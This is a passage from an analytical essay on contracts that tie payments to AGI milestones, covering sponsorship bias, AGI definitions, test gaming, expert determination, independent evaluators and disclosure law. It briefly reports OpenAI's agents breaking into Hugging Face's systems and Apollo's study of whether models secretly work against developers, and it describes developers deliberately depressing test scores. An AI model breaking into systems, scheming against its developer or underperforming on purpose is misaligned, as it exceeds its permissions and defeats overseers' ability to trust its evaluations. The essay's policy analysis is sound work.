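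Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion that favoured the sponsor's product (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The review found no clear difference on harms, but only four papers had compared them, so the estimate was very imprecise.

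The usual signs of poor research did not account for the gap. Sponsored studies were as well designed as the others on most measures, and slightly better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the treatment. However, their written conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Sponsors can get a favourable answer in ways that don't count as errors, such as testing a new drug against a weak dose of the old one or publishing the good trial first. Companies may also be better at picking drugs that work before they pay for a trial. The review can't separate these explanations, so 1.34 is probably an upper estimate of how much sponsorship itself tilts the conclusions.

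*P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) looks for signs of manipulation in the p-values for the main outcomes of phase II and phase III drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as strong as the one observed if the drug did nothing, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%. Phase II trials test whether a drug shows promise. Phase III trials are larger, and companies use them to apply for approval, so a significant phase III result is worth much more.

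If researchers were adjusting near misses to reach significance, p-values would cluster just below 5%. The full set of trials showed no such cluster, but phase III trials sponsored by smaller companies did show a jump at the threshold.

They also found more significant results in phase III than in phase II. This is partly because companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II, so the excess alone is not proof of cheating where the stakes are highest. To measure this effect, they linked trials of the same drug across phases. Dropping weak drugs explained almost all of the excess for large companies, but only part of it for small companies.

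That pattern fits the idea that reputation restrains a company that expects to submit many more drugs to the same regulator, while a small company may depend on a single trial. Other explanations are possible, since small companies also differ in what they study and how experienced their staff are. Both studies measured the effect of having any financial interest in the result, not the effect of milestone payments, in a field with public registers and a demanding regulator. Even with those safeguards, a moderate bias remains, and it appears more in what people choose to test and how they describe the result than in false numbers.

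### Where the comparison with AI holds

Shell's reporting of its oil reserves is the closest match for a declaration of AGI. In both, a company with a financial interest applies a loosely worded standard to its own assets, and outsiders rely on the answer. Shell's staff could overstate reserves without inventing any oil, by reading "reasonable certainty" generously, and a developer could read "most economically valuable work" the same way. The SEC's definition was public, so a regulator could eventually hold Shell to it. Microsoft and OpenAI have never published theirs, and no physical evidence would expose a false AGI claim the way a field that fails to produce exposes overstated reserves.

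An AI developer would find it much harder to repeat what Theranos did. Walgreens' customers had no way to tell whether their test results were right, whereas millions of people use the leading AI models and notice when they fail. Microsoft also had far better access to OpenAI than Walgreens had to Theranos. The partner's eagerness is still a weakness, though. A cloud company that fears losing a developer to a competitor has the same reason Walgreens had not to press its doubts.

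The drug studies are relevant to how AI developers publish test results. Like drug companies, AI developers run most of the early tests of their own products, choose the comparisons and write the summary. They are probably at least as prone to favourable conclusions as drug companies, which have to register their trials. Outsiders can at least rerun a public benchmark for far less than a phase III trial costs. But a contract that named a benchmark would face the problem Auris had with the 510(k) route, because maintainers revise and replace benchmarks as models improve.

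As payers, the cloud companies are only partly comparable to Johnson & Johnson. They have competing models, much as Johnson & Johnson had Verb, but Johnson & Johnson owned Auris outright and could reassign its engineers. No cloud partner can order Anthropic to merge Claude with another model. The partners do control computing power, so Microsoft had both a motive and a means to slow OpenAI's work towards AGI. No public evidence shows that it did.

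A dispute like the Auris one could more easily arise between Google and Anthropic. Google's $30 billion depends on Anthropic's revenue, which depends partly on the chips and data centres that Google supplies. If Google delivered capacity late and Anthropic then missed a target, the accounts would show how much revenue Anthropic had earned but not whose fault the shortfall was. Anthropic would want a clause like the one Auris negotiated, which sets a standard for how hard Google has to try, but the published versions of the agreements don't show whether it has one.

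## Can an independent judge settle whether a milestone has been reached?

No regulator certifies AGI the way the FDA clears a surgical robot. A contract that ties money to AGI, or to any other capability, therefore has to define the milestone and name who will decide whether it has been reached.

The 2019 definition leaves out details that a judge would need to apply it. The judge needs to know which system to examine, because a model with search tools and many copies of itself can do things that a single copy can't. The judge also needs to know which tasks count, which people the system has to beat, how often it has to succeed and how much it may cost to run. If a model writes a usable legal brief in six tries out of ten, at $4,000 a try, a judge couldn't tell from the definition alone whether it "outperforms" a lawyer.

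### A definition, a profit figure or a set of tests

A general definition remains meaningful even after the models have changed completely, but two honest people can apply it and disagree. Suppose office work makes up 40% of all hours worked and 60% of all wages. A system that beats people at every office job, and at nothing else, outperforms them at "most economically valuable work" if the judge counts wages, but not if the judge counts hours. The developer will argue for wages, and a partner whose rights end at the milestone will argue for hours.

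In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to narrow the definition of AGI by rating systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the scale's six levels. Level 0 is no AI, and level 1, "emerging", is about as good as an unskilled person. Level 2 requires a system to match at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, level 3 the 90th and level 4 the 99th. A level 5 system outperforms everyone.

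This settles whom the system has to beat, but it doesn't list the tasks. A developer could still choose tasks that suit its model, or recruit mediocre professionals for the comparison. The required level of performance also matters, because several years could separate a system that matches the median accountant from one that beats nine accountants in ten, and under a revenue share each of those years might be worth billions. Google researchers returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a list of human mental abilities that an AGI should match. They write that the field still lacks an empirical basis for measuring progress.

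If the milestone is a profit figure, accountants can judge whether it has been reached, and they are used to such disputes. But they need rules about which costs to count. Suppose a developer's models bring in $30 billion a year and cost $10 billion to run, while the developer spends another $15 billion a year on training their successors. If the contract ignores training costs, the models earn $20 billion a year and reach a $100 billion target in five years. If it counts them, the models earn $5 billion a year and take twenty years. Under the first rule, a developer that wanted to reach the target early would classify as much spending as possible as training. The reported 2023 test also concerned profits that OpenAI's systems *could* generate, which an accountant can't audit.

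A battery of tests is the most precise of the three. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. Its battery covers ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

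| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores are now old, since GPT-5 came out more than a year before Astra, but they show how much the result depends on the formula. If a contract set the threshold at 90 points, a model could pass without being able to store new memories. If it multiplied the ten scores together and took the tenth root, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, because neither earned any points for long-term storage. Both formulas are defensible, and the companies would choose between them years before they knew which abilities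 models would acquire last.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that they measure human-level thinking, not economically valuable skills, and that the score doesn't predict automation. A system could therefore reach 100 without meeting OpenAI's 2019 definition, or meet the definition without reaching 100. The closest test of economically valuable work may be OpenAI's own GDPval, published in 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's finished work with an experienced colleague's, without knowing which is which. OpenAI chose the occupations largely by total wages, the measure a developer would prefer to hours in the example above.

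### How a developer can game a test

The crudest way to cheat is to train the model on the test questions. A judge can prevent this fairly easily by writing new questions and keeping them secret. Repeated attempts are harder to police. Suppose Calder, the invented developer, has to complete 80% of a set of engineering tasks, and its model's true rate is 76%. If the judge draws 100 fresh tasks, the model has about a one-in-five chance of passing by luck. If Calder can ask for five separate attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to about two in three. With 500 tasks and one attempt, the chance falls to about one in fifty. A careful contract would fix the number of tasks and attempts, and perhaps who pays for the computing power.

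A model's score also depends on the settings used in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which automatically sets how long the model thinks. A developer that wanted a higher score would presumably pick the most expensive setting, and one that wanted to avoid a milestone could pick a weaker setting or hand over an older version of the model. A judge who sees only what the developer supplies can miss such attempts to lower the score.

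Tests can also stop being useful as models improve. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the February 2026 edition of Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so it relied on a survey of 16 staff to judge what they could do. If a contract had named those tests in 2024, they would have been useless by the time a judge needed them.

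Hendrycks and colleagues fix the abilities to be measured but leave the choice of tests open. They describe tasks that anyone can assess by hand, using the best evaluations available at the time. This is probably the right design for a contract that has to last ten years, but it gives the judge a lot of power because the choice of tests largely determines the result.

### What an expert can decide

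Companies that want a specialist to settle a factual dispute often use expert determination, a contract term that sends the question to a named outside expert instead of a court. Buyers and sellers of businesses routinely use it to have an accounting firm resolve disagreements about the final price. It is faster and more private than a lawsuit, and usually there is no appeal.

The contract has to say how the expert is appointed, exactly what the expert decides, and how final the decision is. It can name a person or firm as the expert, or name a body that will choose one if the companies can't agree. It should also give the expert access to whatever evidence the question needs, because an expert doesn't have a court's power to demand documents.

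Courts in England and Delaware rarely overturn an expert's determination. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1992), the English Court of Appeal held that a determination binds both sides unless there is fraud or collusion, or the expert materially departs from the instructions. The determination therefore stands even if the expert answered the right question badly. Many contracts add an exception for "manifest error", which English judges interpret as an error too obvious to dispute.

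The rule about instructions can void a sensible finding on a technical milestone. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), two oil traders had agreed that an inspector would measure the density of a cargo by a particular method. The inspector used a newer and more accurate one, and the Court of Appeal held that the result didn't bind the traders. Similarly, if an AI contract names a benchmark and the expert uses a better version released later by its maintainers, the losing company has a good argument that the finding is void.

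In *Penton Business Media v. Informa* (2018), the Delaware Court of Chancery treated an accounting firm as an expert with authority over a particular factual dispute, and left the legal meaning of the contract to the court. Factual and legal questions are hard to separate for AGI, and the vaguer the milestone is, the less of the dispute an expert can settle. Whether a model drafts contracts better than most lawyers is a question of fact, but a judge might insist on deciding whether "most economically valuable work" refers to hours or wages, because that depends on what the companies agreed.

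### What nobody published about the panel

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their expert panel in one sentence in October 2025, and in April 2026 they stopped tying payments to its verdict. They never published who would sit on it, who would choose and pay its members, what test it would apply or how long it would have to decide.

The lack of a deadline could have been expensive for OpenAI, which had to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. At $30 billion in annual sales, each month of deliberation would have been worth $500 million to Microsoft, so a slow panel would have helped Microsoft almost as much as one that ruled against OpenAI. A refund for the months between declaration and verification would have solved this, but the posts don't mention one.

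The word "verified" is also ambiguous. The panel might have had to decide for itself whether a system was AGI, or only whether OpenAI had reasonable grounds for declaring that it was. OpenAI would win much more often under the second standard. It is also unclear whether either company could have taken the panel's decision to court.

Choosing the members would have been awkward too. Commonly, each side names one person, and those two pick a third, who decides any split. But anyone qualified to judge a frontier model has quite likely worked for an AI developer, owned shares in one or taken research money from one. Microsoft might have objected to a former OpenAI researcher, and OpenAI to an academic who relied on free Azure computing. The remaining candidates would have been independent partly because they had never worked closely with a frontier model, which would have made them less qualified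 to judge one.

### Who pays the judge

The best experiment on this question comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit a yearly emissions report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with a state pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new auditing system, in which the regulator chose each plant's auditor at random and a central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee. Other engineers remeasured the same chimneys at a random sample of the plants, and in the second year an auditor's pay depended partly on how well the two readings agreed.

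Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, as would be expected if they were inventing passing results. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants that weren't paying them, so better auditors alone don't explain the difference. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

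The Gujarat trial changed several things together, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. I would guess that the repeat measurements were essential, because without them a lazy auditor could still have made up a number. A contract that defines AGI by a battery of tests could copy all of the reforms, because a second team can rerun the tests. If the contract uses a general definition, a second team can only offer another opinion.

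Bias is also easier to guard against in a dispute between two companies than in an audit. The plants paid auditors to satisfy an absent regulator, while Microsoft and OpenAI would each have watched the panel for bias towards the other. If each pays half the fee, neither can easily buy a favourable verdict. This protection fails when both want the same verdict. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so shortly before a stock market listing both companies might have welcomed a generous verdict, and nobody on the panel would have represented the people buying the shares.

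### Second readers in cancer trials

Cancer drug trials use independent judges to decide whether a tumour has grown, which is harder than it looks. Doctors at each hospital read their own patients' scans and often know which drug the patient is taking, so companies send copies to radiologists elsewhere who know neither the drug nor the hospital's reading. Researchers call this blinded independent central review.

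*Blinded independent central review of progression in cancer clinical trials* (Amit, Mannino and colleagues, 2011) compared hospital doctors' and independent central reviewers' readings of cancer progression across 27 trials. The two sets of readings gave very similar estimates of how much a drug helped, even though they often disagreed about individual patients. A hospital doctor's errors tend to affect both the treatment and control groups, so most of them cancel when researchers compare the groups.

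Judging a milestone means deciding whether one system has crossed a fixed line. There is no comparison group, so any optimism in the judgment directly biases the result. Small cancer trials without a comparison group have the same problem, since their main result is often the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Dello Russo, Cappoli and colleagues (2021) found that local doctors in phase II trials reported significantly higher response rates than independent central reviewers did. An independent judge is therefore more useful for a milestone than for an ordinary drug comparison.

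The central readers still depend on the hospital, because they see only the scans that the local doctor ordered. If the doctor decides the drug has failed and stops treatment, there may be no further scans to read. An expert panel would depend on an AI developer in much the same way if it received only the test logs the developer chose.

### Years of testing instead of one verdict

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has built something closer to a standing judge of technical claims. Quantum computing companies had been promising useful machines for years, and outsiders couldn't tell which promises were realistic. In 2024, DARPA set up the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether any of these companies could, by 2033, build a quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs.

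A company first spends about six months describing the machine it intends to build. If the description convinces DARPA's reviewers, the company spends a year defending its research plan, including the risks. In the final stage, government scientists test the hardware. DARPA pays a company up to about $1 million for the first stage, $15 million for the second and $300 million for the third. Nearly 20 companies started in 2025, and 11 moved on to the second stage that November. Microsoft, which makes its own quantum hardware, had already reached the last phase of an earlier, smaller programme.

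DARPA's target is economic, like the reported AGI profit test, but its reviewers examine the engineering behind it instead of waiting for sales, and they start years before the deadline. A panel that first meets on the day of a declaration has to learn how the developer's systems work while a partner loses or gains hundreds of millions of dollars a month. Microsoft and OpenAI could have appointed their panel at signing and had it test each new model, which would have cost little compared with a $6 billion annual payment.

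Two features of DARPA's reviews would be hard to copy in a commercial contract. DARPA pays for the reviews and wants accurate results for its own purposes, which no party to such a contract can claim. Companies also take part voluntarily, for the money and the endorsement. DARPA announces which companies advance but keeps their technical details confidential, so the public learns little about the reasons for its decisions.

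### The evaluators who moved in

AI companies began letting outsiders work inside their offices in autumn 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In September, Dario Amodei promised stronger outside assessment of Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, enough access, freedom to publish, and independence, meaning they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has three tiers of access. METR, the only group in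 the highest tier, can publish without Anthropic's approval, but SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest, needs it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November. The terms that Apollo Research and Transluce have published are the most detailed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
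| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI approves which employees the team can talk to freely | OpenAI approves the team and decides on requests for more access |
| Limits on publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public | Redactions of confidential information; staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Redactions; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

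METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged this study is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

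In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four groups could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale said the limits on access could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

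Money is less of a problem here than it was in Gujarat. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, though developers give it free access and computing credits, which it also uses for its own research. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. But the developers still pick their evaluators. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't choose its examiners or make them leave.

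### A threshold at almost exactly two

METR has already done something close to judging a milestone. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and let METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic conceded the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

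In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration of R&D. The two described the same numbers differently even though Anthropic cooperated and no payment depended on the answer.

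METR carried out this review as part of a larger assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using about 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. It estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If a $10 billion payment had depended on the pace doubling, it would probably have been due under a contract that asked for the judge's best estimate, but the evidence would have fallen far short under one that required the judge to be 95% sure. Drafters who focus on the threshold can easily forget to specify how certain the judge has to be.

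METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Redaction would matter much less to a partner in a private contract, who could read the full finding under a promise of confidentiality. Customers and shareholders would see only the verdict and would have to trust it.

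### Whether evaluators could judge a contract

METR probably has enough access at Anthropic to decide most capability milestones. The groups at OpenAI don't, especially for systems OpenAI keeps internal. Transluce can't publish anything about internal-only models, though it will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation. Under the terms Transluce describes, a commercial partner gets neither a public version of those findings nor the unredacted one.

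The partner would also have to accept the judge. Google or Microsoft could fairly object to evaluators whom the developer chose and could stop inviting. Either company would want a say in the appointment, a fixed term for the judge, and a rule that the developer can't cut off the judge's access during a dispute.

How much access a developer gives the panel is likely to depend on which finding would benefit it. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI needed the panel to confirm AGI before its payments stopped, so it would have had a strong reason to open its records. A developer that benefits from an inconclusive finding has a reason to withhold records, and the easiest way to get such a finding is to narrow the scope of the review. A contract can address this by requiring the panel to rule against whichever company withholds evidence.

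Evaluators already inside the company have one advantage over a panel that can act only on a declaration, because people who test every new model would notice a milestone that the developer reached but did not disclose. They could report to the developer and its partner each quarter, so the developer would no longer control when the question came up.

Judging milestones might cause METR to lose the open conversations that make it useful now. Anthropic's employees can talk to METR much as they would to a colleague who works on risk. If a remark in the canteen could trigger a $30 billion payment or end a licence, the company's lawyers would want to sit in on those conversations. It would be safer to give the contract to a separate group, which could rerun METR's tests without working alongside METR's staff.

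## What must a developer disclose about its models and its partners' rights?

Outsiders rely on disclosure law to learn about a milestone contract, and no law specifically requires a developer to announce that a partner's rights depend on a claim about its models. Safety laws in California, New York and the European Union cover dangerous capabilities. Securities law requires disclosure of important contracts, but mainly from publicly traded companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and OpenAI is still private.

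### What the safety laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarise the results of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework.

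The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model is likely enough to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer could wrongly claim or deny that a model was AGI without breaking this rule, provided it didn't mislead anyone about these dangers.

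New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ban on false statements as California's law. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's legislators cut their maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. At $30 billion in annual sales, OpenAI would pay $1 million in revenue share about every 90 minutes, so fines of this size would hardly deter a developer with a milestone at stake.

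Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might notice test results that a developer left out, but one who only checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework has little reason to ask for its contracts with investors.

The EU's AI Act covers capability more broadly. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give businesses that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, whether or not they are dangerous. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving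 misleading answers to a formal request.

The EU presumes that a model belongs in the most powerful group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Describing the model modestly doesn't remove this duty, but the developer can argue that the model is an exception and doesn't pose the usual risks, which gives it a reason to play the model down.

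### Would anyone catch a capability that a developer played down?

If Brightwater, the invented cloud company, gives Calder free computing until one of Calder's models can run week-long engineering projects unaided, Calder has a reason to report weak results, perhaps by testing the model with little computing power.

The California and New York bans would apply only if those results also misled people about catastrophic risk. The results might do so, because a model that can run a long software project alone may also be able to run a cyberattack alone. Calder would find it awkward to publish poor engineering scores next to alarming hacking scores.

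But both states exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Calder could reply that the cheap setting is the one most customers use. The regulator would then need Calder's internal results. Both laws help a little, because a developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the full version for five years. The best evidence of Calder's motive would be its contract with Brightwater, which neither state requires it to submit.

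Close cases would be even harder. For example, a court would struggle to call Anthropic's public statement about the speed-up of its research unreasonable, because one of METR's own figures was so close to the threshold.

A developer can also avoid the ban by saying less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law encourages AI companies not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. This is partly right. Large developers can't skip the required summaries, but interviews and essays, where OpenAI's leaders have made most of their statements about AGI, are voluntary.

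The public can see least about the models that a developer keeps to itself. California and New York both require large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the state keeps it confidential. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's internal models could end years before its licence to released products. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold back a very strong model, and the public might not have known it existed.

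### What a stock market listing reveals

A company that offers shares to the US public must describe the main risks to its business, file its material contracts and disclose large dealings with its directors, executives and major voting shareholders. The SEC reviews these filings but doesn't vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus has the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents.

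Before Anthropic filed, outsiders had to rely on its suppliers' accounts. Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic's two largest computing deals, with Google and Amazon, appeared in those accounts only within larger totals. Anthropic's filing was an improvement because it showed that Google could tie its $30 billion to revenue.

The exhibits are still incomplete. Rijo's inventory includes two office leases but no cloud services contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although these are among Anthropic's largest commitments. Companies generally don't have to file contracts they make in the ordinary course of business, and Anthropic presumably classed these that way. But companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends, so the SEC could reasonably have asked for them. A technical milestone in an unfiled cloud contract, such as a standard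 for chip performance, could go undisclosed.

Anthropic's share structure may also exempt its future deals with Amazon and Google from the SEC's rule on related-party dealings. The rule covers holders of more than 5% of a class of *voting* shares, and Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, which keep them from electing directors. The rule would still apply if they counted as related parties for another reason, and Anthropic would still have to file any material contract with them made outside the ordinary course of business.

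Anthropic warned investors about its partners. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* quotes its description of the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". In an earlier draft of the prospectus, quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Anthropic said that relying on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest" and affect its access to computing power. Those warnings concern what the partners might do to Anthropic. The published accounts of the prospectus don't mention a warning that Anthropic might have reason to describe its own business differently because a partner's money depends on the description.

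CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that nearly a third of the 335-page filing is about risks, and Anthropic says its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". thezvi thinks the filing still played down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated controlling AI as a fairly ordinary problem. A company can list every risk and still give investors the impression that the worst ones are mild.

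### Who decides that a term is not material

Until 2019, a company that wanted to black out part of a contract usually had to ask the SEC first. Now it can do so without asking if it treats the information as private and considers it not material. It marks each omission, and SEC staff can ask to see the full text.

Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When Amazon filed its letter to OpenAI, the relevant investors were Amazon's. GeekWire noted that Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending that year, and its shareholders already knew that it might have to pay another $35 billion. They could reasonably consider the exact event that would trigger the payment unimportant.

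That event mattered far more to OpenAI, which had $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025. OpenAI's shareholders would have wanted to know what it had to achieve or declare to get the money. But OpenAI was private and filed nothing, so the duty to disclose fell on the company for which the milestone mattered less.

Anthropic now files disclosures about its own deals, so it has to judge materiality from its own shareholders' viewpoint. It redacted the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. In its defence, investors know that the funding depends on revenue, and Anthropic has plenty of cash without it. But Google, which knows the targets, was among the partners that bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement alongside the listing (*Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom*, 2026), while ordinary buyers had to value the company without knowing them.

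### What OpenAI told its investors

A private company can sell shares to wealthy investors and institutions without a public prospectus. In a document given to prospective investors, which CNBC saw in March 2026, OpenAI said that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. It also listed its dependence on Taiwanese chips, about $665 billion in estimated computing commitments through 2030, and lawsuits by Elon Musk and by users' families. OpenAI told Reuters that the passage on Microsoft was a standard legal risk factor.

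CNBC's account doesn't mention AGI, although OpenAI's payments to Microsoft still depended on it that month. The full document may have covered it. But a list of risks is a poor place to look for this kind of conflict of interest, because lawyers drafting one look for events that could hurt the company. Verified AGI would have helped OpenAI by ending the payments, and the prospect of that benefit creates the temptation to exaggerate.

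Some private investors learned about the AGI clause from documents OpenAI gave them. The public learned of the reported profit test only when the press obtained those documents.

### Liability for false claims

Securities fraud rules also cover private companies, which is why the SEC could sue Theranos. They can apply to a company that understates good news, too. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued a company that had falsely denied being in merger talks, because they had sold before the merger became public and missed the higher price. The US Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. If a developer falsely denied having reached a lucrative milestone, employees who sold their shares at the lower price could bring a similar claim.

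Investors would have a much weaker claim if the developer had said nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate Rule 10b-5, the main securities anti-fraud rule. An omission violates the rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

Many claims about AGI are opinions, which get some legal protection. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a sincere opinion in a prospectus isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A chief executive who wrote that he believed a model was AGI would risk liability if he omitted that the company's own researchers had just concluded otherwise. It is less clear whether he would also have to disclose that declaring AGI could save the company $6 billion a year. An investor could argue that the savings affect how much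 weight the opinion deserves, but the company might answer that everyone expects an executive to be optimistic about his own product.

Liability is strictest for a public offering. Investors who sue over a false statement in a prospectus don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price fell to $50 because a material statement in the prospectus proved false, the company's liability could reach about $32 billion, though it could reduce this by proving that something else caused part of the fall. This liability is a far stronger deterrent than a $1 million fine, but it protects investors, not customers or people whom a model might harm.

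### The FTC and advertising

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices whether or not a company is listed. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. In 2025 the agency took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, though tests found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. A false benchmark score would be a similar case, but the claim "We have built AGI" would be much harder to disprove. A developer that understated its model's abilities would rarely hurt the customers who bought it, unless the understatement concerned safety.

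In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The reports mention no questions about milestone rights, but the FTC can subpoena contracts that the public has never seen. It probably obtained some of them in its earlier study of the cloud partnerships, though it has to protect companies' trade secrets.

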